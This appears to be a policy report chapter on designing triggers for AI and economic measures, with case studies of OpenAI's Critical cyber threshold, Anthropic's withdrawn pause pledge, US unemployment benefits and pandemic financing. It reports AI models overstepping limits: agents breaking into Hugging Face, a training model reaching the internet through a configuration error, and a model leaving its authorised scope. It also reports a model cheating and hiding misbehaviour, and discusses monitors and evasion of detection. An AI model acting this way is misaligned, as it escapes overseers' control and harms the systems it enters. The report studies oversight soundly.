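In the previous section, a prepared government that expected time horizons to double every four months set its trigger at 59 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have activated that trigger under METR's standard scoring method, but it would have under either alternative. The choice of scoring rule would therefore have determined whether the government started a compulsory waiting period. A law that uses time horizons has to specify the scoring rule in advance, along with what officials should do if the result is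 unreliable.

METR also had to use judgement, relying on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable way to handle bad data, but it means that an expert's assessment decided the question, with the measurement as one input. Under METR's standard method, a model that cheats more gets a lower time horizon, although a government might have good reason to worry about it more.

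METR's independence has limits. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### AI R&D automation

The most direct way to detect AI-accelerated AI research is to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic began publishing such a measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index divides the work of developing Anthropic's models into 378 kinds of task and rates each on a scale that Epoch AI devised.

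The scale runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. In *AI is now building AI*, Anjaly Raj explains that AI "collaborates" at level 3, where it does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, that share rose to 3 per cent in April, 14 per cent in June and 26 per cent in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any task.

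According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages. It then compared a sample with ratings by its staff. Claude's rating matched a staff member's exactly 59 per cent of the time and came within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time.

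Despite the 97 per cent figure, the estimated share of work that Claude leads could be very wrong. "Collaborates" and "leads" are one level apart, so ratings could all be within one level of the truth and still confuse the two. Staff disagreement also shows that the levels are vague.

That vagueness would matter in a trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about slow progress once AI systems "substantially" automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's work had reached level 3 or above by August. The company was well past the 50 per cent threshold if "substantially" means that AI collaborates, but only about halfway to it if the word means that AI leads.

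A rising share of AI-led work does not prove that progress is speeding up. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, even though the share of work led by Claude had risen more than twentyfold since February. The technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, also published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

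METR's November assessment put the speed-up closer to a doubling. It fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress has sped up by a factor of about two, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

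A policy could activate when the pace of AI progress doubles, but whether it has doubled depends on how it is measured. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was only catching up with its rivals. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

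Much of the evidence for acceleration came from unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Officials who can test only public models would therefore detect an acceleration late. Even with internal data, a single speed-up does not show that each improvement is making the next one faster. Officials would need repeated measurements to distinguish such a loop from a one-off jump.

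Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity is different from a company's. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

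The biggest gap is the lack of independent measurement. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but it does not explain why a government inspector bound to secrecy should not see them.

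A government would also need figures from every frontier company. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. A shared list of research tasks would help officials compare companies, but Epoch AI, which drew one up, says its list would not be enough on its own to monitor or forecast automation.

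### Unemployment

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger in its economic framework because people understand it, statisticians measure it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. It is also much harder for an AI company to manipulate than a test score.

The unemployment rate responds late, because a firm that adopts AI can stop hiring, let contracts run out and leave vacancies unfilled long before it dismisses anyone. A trigger that requires unemployment to stay above a threshold for three months cannot activate until about three months after the rate first crosses it. That may be soon enough for a benefit that the government has already prepared, but far too late to start preparing one.

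The unemployment rate also doesn't measure pay. An analyst who loses a $60,000 job and quickly takes one at $40,000 still counts as employed. In a made-up example, AI eliminates three million jobs in a workforce of 170 million, about the size of America's. Half of those workers quickly take lower-paid jobs, a quarter stop looking, and a quarter keep searching. Only the last group counts as unemployed, so the rate rises by just about 0.4 percentage points.

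Anthropic therefore wants governments to also watch workforce participation, underemployment, wages and workers' share of national income. Wage data would show the analyst's loss, and participation data would show the people who stopped looking for work. Each measure can mislead, however. Participation, for example, also falls when a large generation retires.

An ordinary recession or a collapse in AI investment can also push unemployment up. In the second case, the trigger would indicate mass displacement just as AI progress was stalling. Company statements do not establish whether AI caused the job losses, because a manager may blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

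Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others is more informative, and the Stanford study of payroll records did this for young workers. It still took years of data, and economists continue to disagree about the cause. A benefit can start before the cause is known, because people who can't pay the rent after losing a job need help whether they lost it to AI or a recession. But whether to retrain people out of exposed occupations depends on the cause, because many of the old jobs will return if it was a recession.

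### Serious incidents

An incident can show what tests miss, because it happens outside the laboratory. Before July 2026, planners could only estimate how likely AI agents were to break into another company's computers without instructions. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some of its training, as Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

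Waiting for serious incidents means accepting at least one, which is intolerable if the first could be an engineered disease. Serious incidents are also rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety.

Near misses are more frequent than accidents and come earlier. Anthropic uses a monitor to check each action by agents on its most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the monitor had blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A regulator could track that rate every month. The number of blocked actions alone would mislead, because it would double if the company ran twice as many agents. But the rate could also fall because the company had made its monitor less strict.

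A worse possibility is that near misses fall because models have learned to evade detection. For this reason, METR would become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly. METR took some comfort from OpenAI's having detected and reported this. So a rise in near misses can justify tightening a safeguard, but a fall should not lead to relaxing one until investigators have found out why it happened.

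### Matching the indicator to the measure

The first section introduced Sarma and colleagues' rule that security measures should follow demonstrated capability and economic measures should follow observed effects. The rule rests on a distinction between what AI can do, where people use it, and how society changes as a result. Use can come years after capability, and social change can come years after use.

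A useful trigger measures the problem that the policy is meant to address. If a government started a basic income because a model had passed an accounting exam, it could be ten years early, since passing the exam doesn't show that people have lost work. Low unemployment is also a bad reason to leave a laboratory unprotected, because it doesn't measure the threats to the laboratory.

The rule fits activation better than preparation, because responding to observed effects depends on disruption unfolding over years, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. A finance ministry could start preparing payments when AI can do most of an office worker's tasks in realistic trials, and start paying when wages or employment fall.

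The same test result can be a reason to activate one policy and to prepare another. For example, a demonstration that AI can run a company's accounts without help could matter for policies on both fraud and employment.

### The dispute over trip wires

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests designed to last for years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts argue about what they mean once a model reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They see indicators as useful for structuring regular assessments and giving officials a shared vocabulary.

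The same report nonetheless recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as the 50 per cent share of AI research described above or an AI system that can complete several-week software projects on its own. The recommendations are consistent, because these triggers would require planners to reconsider their assumptions without dictating what they do next.

The history of milestones that passed without a response can also support automatic triggers. Nobody had promised to act when a model passed the bar exam, so the lack of response is unsurprising. Arguments over whether a threshold matters can last for months, and companies that would lose from the measure have a strong incentive to prolong them. If the legislature decides on the response in advance, companies can plan for it and workers know what help to expect.

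US unemployment insurance offers some evidence for this view. Its automatic extension dates from 1970 and can start late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it. Anthropic proposes a better automatic trigger, which makes sense because the need recurs in every recession and is well understood.

AI capabilities are less familiar, so the case for automatic action depends on how much damage a false alarm would do. Extra weeks of unemployment benefit are easy to stop, and most of the money goes to people who need it anyway. Nationalising a laboratory because of one test result would be reckless, especially when the result can be 11 hours or 270, so the trigger for a measure like that should start an urgent review. A short waiting period for a new model would do an intermediate amount of damage if the alarm were false, and could begin automatically if it also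 ended automatically.

### A trigger with two indicators

A government can rely less on any one indicator by combining two. Suppose it has prepared an emergency benefit for workers displaced by AI. One indicator is triggered when unemployment has been above 6 per cent for three months, and the other when employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 5 per cent in a year relative to other occupations.

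The numbers in this example are invented. If AI is displacing workers on a large scale, the unemployment indicator fires 80 per cent of the time and the occupation indicator 70 per cent. If it is not, the unemployment indicator gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time and the occupation indicator 10 per cent. Their errors are assumed to be independent within each scenario, so a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other.

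If the rule requires both indicators, the chance of detecting displacement is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. If either indicator is enough, the trigger misses displacement only when both indicators miss it, a chance of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. But it gives a false alarm whenever either indicator does, a chance of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent.

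The last column uses the formula and the other invented values from the section on deciding whether to prepare. There, the probability of displacement was 20 per cent, the harm from a false alarm was 30, and the value of waiting was 6.

| Rule | Missed alarms | False alarms | Value of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment alone | 20% | 20% | 8.8 |
| Exposed occupations alone | 30% | 10% | 10.0 |
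| Both required | 44% | 2% | 10.2 |
| Either is enough | 6% | 28% | 8.6 |

Requiring both indicators is slightly better than relying on exposed occupations alone, even though it misses almost half of the real cases, because false alarms do a lot of harm and displacement is fairly unlikely. If the harm from a false alarm were only 10, accepting either indicator would be best, with a value of 13.0 compared with 10.6 for requiring both. The government does best by accepting either indicator when that harm is below 20, relying on exposed occupations alone when it is between 20 and about 26, and requiring both when it is higher.

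The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because an ordinary recession raises unemployment and may also lead firms to cut exposed jobs, such as junior programming, more than others. Suppose this raises the chance that both indicators give a false alarm together from 2 to 8 per cent, without changing either one's own false-alarm rate. Requiring both is then worth only 8.8 and accepting either is worth 10.0, which reverses their ranking. A planner should therefore look for indicators that go wrong for different reasons, such as unemployment and direct evidence that firms are using AI to do the work of people they no longer employ.

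The government could also use the two rules for different steps. The minister has to review the evidence and get the payment system ready if either indicator fires, and the payments start if both fire. With independent errors, a needless review would happen in 28 per cent of cases without displacement and take some weeks of officials' time, while payments would start by mistake in only 2 per cent. In the 38 per cent of cases with displacement where just one indicator fires, the minister would already be reviewing the evidence and could start the payments herself.

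## What happened when earlier triggers were reached?

The emergency benefit with two indicators is a hypothetical example, but AI companies and public institutions have set real triggers, and several have since been reached. These cases include false alarms and missed alarms. In others, the trigger fired too late to be of much use, or whoever had promised the response changed the promise before the trigger fired.

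### From proposal to framework

Holden Karnofsky set out the usual form of if-then commitments in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. In the standard wording, from Karnofsky (2024), if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if needed. The delay makes this a commitment, because without it a developer could release the model before finishing the mitigations and say it was still working on them.

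The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argued that people could support such commitments without agreeing on whether the dangers were close. At the time, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would write one by the 2025 AI summit in France.

Some of this has since become law, for example in California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and noted that its main framework goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says this document is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and contains nothing binding on the company's internal use of models.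 If he is right, a regulator may be unable to enforce the promises that matter most in a fast scenario.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability for cyberattacks.

| Level | Condition | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
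| Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. The classification was a precaution, so the case is weak evidence of how accurately the threshold detects danger, but it shows that a company can apply a safeguard before it has proof.

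Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the rest continue.

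On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had met the condition. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running the browser.

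OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber capabilities. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as monitors that detect and stop suspicious activity, must catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI warned that false alarms from these monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

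### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The framework does require extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. It is less clear whether the framework also required OpenAI to halt development.

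On a strict reading, a company that cannot rule out the Critical level should stop all work on the model until it has written the standard. OpenAI did not do that. On a lenient reading, the duty to halt begins only when the company confirms that the model is Critical, and by then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient. Oddly, this reading means a company never has to halt as long as it finishes the safeguards before it confirms that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI also decides for itself when to confirm. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

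The framework had also stated that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. In mid-August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training runs as a work in progress. OpenAI explained Astra's safeguards in blog posts instead, so outsiders could not compare them with a standard written in advance. When the earlier framework appeared, the AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the text did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and so was not much of a commitment.

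The threshold still had an effect. OpenAI disclosed its finding within a day, slowed the model down and restricted its most dangerous features. It might have done some of this without a framework, but the framework gave staff a reason to raise the question and gave outsiders a text they could hold the company to.

### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI stopped more work in response to incidents than because of the threshold. Astra played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, but the two came within weeks of each other and news reports often conflated them. For most of the measures, OpenAI's own accounts, mainly *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, make it possible to tell whether an incident or the threshold prompted them.

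| OpenAI's action in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|
| Stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Mainly the incident |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and monitored all its use of tools | Critical threshold |
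| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities | Critical threshold |
| Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September | A second incident |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety standards |

In the second incident, a model in training gained limited access to the internet by exploiting an error in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that a second model, assigned to monitor it, detected this. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It has since built a central control that can stop any research run within 35 seconds.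 If the control breaks down, it blocks every request to the models it covers until it works again.

GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither category neatly. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cites it as an example of a model held back because meeting the company's safety standards required more time. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a fault in the model's behaviour, whereas the framework's thresholds measure capabilities. The framework also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a Critical model, so it may have supported the decision, but OpenAI did not attribute the delay to a threshold.

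A framework that lists only capabilities therefore leaves out some of the best reasons to stop. A developer could decide in advance to pause if an agent escapes its test environment. OpenAI had no such rule, and both times it had to decide during the pause how long it would last and what conditions would end it.

These decisions were expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also complains that it paused without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed a shared if-then commitment, under which every company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability.

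OpenAI would base that level partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but nobody outside the company can check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

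### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures those models required. That version already included an exception for an emergency in which a reckless rival was racing ahead.

The policy's best-known trigger was reached in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards the policy required. This is the clearest case of a developer keeping an if-then commitment. But earlier that month, Anthropic had made the required security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to protect the model against some of the company's more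 sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Several laboratories are usually within months of one another, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

Anthropic gave several reasons for its new policy. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help, and governments had shown little interest in requiring them of everyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing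 regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

The goals are promises with dates instead of conditions. In February Anthropic promised to build, by January 2027, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its defences against biological and chemical weapons. The system was to match all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for those weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, by the company's own assessment, it finished in October, almost three months early. That work is useful, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if it could not meet a goal just as a dangerous model was ready.

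Calvin objects that version 3.0 abandons any commitment to slow down or stop alone when Anthropic cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions very strictly, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

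The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but it does not answer Calvin, who was asking about a promise. A company's good record does not give governments and rivals something to plan around, as a published commitment to stop would. Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger. Mengesha and colleagues, arguing from the opposite side, similarly warn that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces it. OpenAI's framework has a related exception that lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival.

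In November Anthropic reached another of its thresholds, for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress caused by AI. The threshold is met when AI doubles the pace of progress relative to the reference pace, or is expected to. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic warned that it might be near this point in documents filed on 2 November for its stock market listing. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as reached. The policy calls for additional safety measures, such as wider monitoring, stronger security and more testing for weaknesses, but does not require a pause.

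This threshold had also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision can make a threshold more precise as well as weaker. But when a company rewrites a condition a few months before meeting it, outsiders need both versions to judge how much the promise constrained the company.

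Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, even though it had already withdrawn the pledge that might have required a delay. InfoCom reports that the company told TechCrunch the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident, and Amodei presents such steps as voluntary. The policy may change again, since IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that the company's prospectus discusses updates meant "to keep humans in control of frontier model development".

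### Unemployment formulas that switch off in a long slump

Public triggers have a longer record. The US Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, provides up to 13 more weeks of payments to people who have used up their ordinary unemployment insurance, which lasts 26 weeks in most states. It starts in a state when unemployment there meets one of three conditions.

| Measure | Condition | Where it applies |
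|---|---|---|
| *I*, the insured unemployment rate, averaged over 13 weeks | *I* ≥ 5% and *I* ≥ 1.2 × the average for the same weeks of the previous two years | Every state |
| *I* | *I* ≥ 6% | States that choose it |
| *U*, the total unemployment rate, averaged over three months | *U* ≥ 6.5% and *U* ≥ 1.1 × the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years | States that choose it |

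Under the last condition, the extension grows to 20 weeks if *U* is at least 8 per cent.

The insured rate is the number of people drawing ordinary benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers. It leaves out people looking for a first job, the self-employed, and anyone whose benefits have run out, so a long slump can lower it. In 2009, during one of the worst slumps since the 1930s, total unemployment in the United States reached 10 per cent, but the insured rate peaked at only about 5 per cent. Even then, the only trigger that applies everywhere was barely within reach of the national average.

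Averaging the insured unemployment rate over 13 weeks delays payments. If a state's rate jumps from 1.5 to 10 per cent in one week and stays there, the average passes the 5 per cent threshold only in the sixth week, and payments can start about three weeks after that. This delay does little harm after a sudden shock, since most people still have months of ordinary benefits left. It matters more when unemployment rises slowly and many people use up their insurance before the average reaches the threshold.

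States also apply different rules because some triggers are optional. They normally pay half the cost of the extension, which discourages them from adopting these triggers. Many adopted the one based on total unemployment only after Congress agreed in February 2009 to temporarily pay the full cost. Until then, one state could extend benefits while another with the same unemployment rate did not. Congress had passed a separate emergency extension in June 2008, about six months after the recession began, without waiting for the triggers to be met.

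The comparison with earlier years can end a benefit extension while unemployment is still high. Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 10 per cent and stays there. For the first two years, the current rate is far above at least one of the earlier rates. In the third year, the rate would have to be 11 per cent to keep the extension going, so the extension stops even though job prospects have not improved. From the end of 2010, Congress let states look back three years instead of two, but that only postponed the problem. California lost its extension in May 2012, when its unemployment rate was still about 11 per cent.

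The rule suited its original purpose, which was to detect a new slump and ignore states where unemployment is always high. In a lasting fall in demand for human work, payments would begin as jobs disappeared and end about two years later because the jobs had not come back, which is the reverse of what is needed. The insured unemployment rate would also miss the young people who, according to the Stanford payroll evidence, have been the most affected so far.

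### The vaccine contracts of 2009

After an outbreak of bird flu in the mid-2000s, several European governments, including those of Britain and Germany, signed what journalists later called sleeping contracts. A manufacturer reserved capacity for a pandemic vaccine, and the order took effect if the World Health Organization (WHO) declared phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale.

Phase 6 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, regardless of how ill people became. A new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, met this condition within weeks of its discovery, and the WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009.

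The disease proved much milder than planners had feared. In July the British government's reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths. Deirdre Hine's official review, published a year later, counted 457. Later research put deaths worldwide at roughly 150,000 to 575,000, comparable to seasonal influenza, though far more of the dead were young.

Governments were left with vaccine they did not need. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than one person in ten, and cancelled 50 million. The surplus arose partly because the disease was mild and partly because one dose turned out to be enough for most adults. Planners had expected everyone to need two, so this halved demand. Britain's contract with Baxter had a break clause, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so the government had to negotiate to cancel part of the GlaxoSmithKline order.

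The WHO's declaration followed the trigger as written, since the virus had spread as the definition required. The false alarm came from tying the trigger to a purchase whose value depended on severity. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg criticised the WHO in 2011 for not assessing severity in a consistent and understandable way, but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration.

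Waiting for better evidence would also have been dangerous. Making a new influenza vaccine took about six months, and in June nobody knew how dangerous the virus would be in winter. Even with the contracts, vaccination in Britain began only in late October, when the autumn wave was close to its peak. A more severe virus would have killed many people before the doses arrived. Hine judged the British response proportionate and effective overall.

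A better contract could have used the declaration only to reserve the factory and start production, and let the government confirm the full order in stages as it learned about severity and dosage. In 2013 the WHO separated its global phases from national action, so that each country would decide how to respond based on its own assessment of the risk.

### Pandemic insurance that paid late

The World Bank designed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when money arrived too slowly. From 2017 it offered the poorest countries insurance worth up to $425 million in total. Investors bought bonds that paid high interest, but they lost some or all of their money if a serious outbreak met certain conditions. Donor governments, chiefly Japan and Germany, helped pay the premiums.

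The conditions covered the number of deaths, the growth of the outbreak and its spread across borders. For Ebola, the insurance paid only after at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. In the epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, more than 2,200 people died, but only a handful of cases crossed the border. The insurance paid nothing because the disease had been largely contained within one country, although a smaller cash fund within the facility did help. The economist Olga Jonas, who had worked on pandemic policy at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the facility's design was at fault and that countries needed money before an outbreak became large.

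COVID-19 met the conditions, but late. The contracts did not allow any payment until 12 weeks after an outbreak began, here 23 March 2020. The growth condition delayed payment further because it depended on confirmed cases, and many of the countries covered could test few people. The payment of $195.84 million became due on 17 April, 11 weeks after the WHO had declared an international emergency. By then, about 150,000 people had died worldwide. The money came to about $3 million for each of the 64 countries.

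Investors had reason to want strict conditions, because they could price the risk only if the trigger used published figures that nobody could dispute. Each condition that made a payment less likely also lowered the premium. But the conditions removed the advantage of speed. World Bank officials, using their judgement, announced a pandemic package of up to $12 billion on 3 March, more than six weeks before the automatic trigger led to a payment. The package was about 60 times as large as the insurance payment. The World Bank later dropped plans for a second round of bonds.

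### Comparing the failures

| Case | False alarm | Missed alarm | Delay | Promise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | None apparent | It did not cover the incidents | Little, by OpenAI's account | Disputed, since only part of the work stopped |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Never used | Unknown | Not applicable | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| Extended Benefits | Not the main problem | Long slumps; states without optional triggers | Weeks to months | No, but Congress added emergency programmes |
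| Vaccine contracts | Yes, for severity | No | Doses came near the peak | Orders cut afterwards |
| Pandemic insurance | No | Ebola, 2018 to 2020 | 11 weeks after the emergency declaration | No, but the World Bank did not renew it |

The public triggers mostly failed because of their conditions. Once a formula or contract applied, the money or vaccine arrived, even when that made little sense. The companies' conditions drew attention to real dangers, but the companies could reinterpret, revise or withdraw the promised responses. Law and contract probably explain much of the difference. Nobody could have made Anthropic pause, whereas a laid-off worker can appeal if a state withholds a benefit.

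Five cases cannot establish that pattern, especially since they were included because they went wrong or caused an argument. Inquiries investigate serious failures, while triggers that work are rarely reviewed. The cases therefore can't show how often triggers fail, or that automatic triggers usually do. The company cases are also limited because most of the evidence about what OpenAI and Anthropic did comes from the companies themselves.

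Some lessons do not depend on how the cases were chosen. It follows from arithmetic alone that a formula comparing unemployment with earlier years will stop responding to a permanent rise. One example is enough to show that a trigger can measure spread when the response should depend on severity. Claims about how often something happens require researchers to list a group of triggers before anyone knows the outcomes, then follow all of them. Extended Benefits would suit such a study well because it has more than half a century of figures from every state. For AI, a researcher could start with the sixteen companies that promised frameworks in 2024 and record which of them published one, which thresholds their models reached, and what each company then did.

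## Who should activate a measure, and how should the conditions be announced?

OpenAI decided for itself when Astra had reached the Critical level. By contrast, a formula determines when a US state extends unemployment benefits, so no official has to decide. A government could use either approach for an AI measure. It could also write a trigger that requires legislators to vote, or one that only starts a public review.

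### Four ways to activate a measure

| Design | Existing example | Speed | Who answers for a mistake | How the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic activation by law | US Extended Benefits | Weeks after the figures change | The legislators who wrote the formula | By formula or new law |
| Decision by an agency | Extra capital requirements for British banks | The same day, if necessary | The agency's leaders, before parliament | The agency reverses it |
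| Compulsory vote | US Medicare funding warning | Months | Every legislator who votes | On a date in the law, or by another vote |
| Public review | The Bank of England's open letters on inflation | Weeks, for the review alone | The reviewers for their reasoning, ministers for doing nothing | There is no measure to end |

If a measure activates automatically, companies have no one to lobby when its conditions are met. But if the formula for activating it is bad, no one in office is clearly responsible, because an official who applies it correctly has done her job and the legislators who wrote it may have retired.

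An agency can act before the damage shows up in statistics. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee decides every quarter how much extra capital banks must hold against a downturn. On 11 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it cut the requirement from 1 per cent of risk-weighted UK lending to zero, with immediate effect. A formula based on bank losses would not have cut it yet, because the losses had not happened.

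An agency can judge independently only if its members are independent. A reader commenting on Bullock's article points out that the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the country's technology regulation, at will. If the same applied to a new AI agency, any power the law gave the agency would in practice belong to the president.

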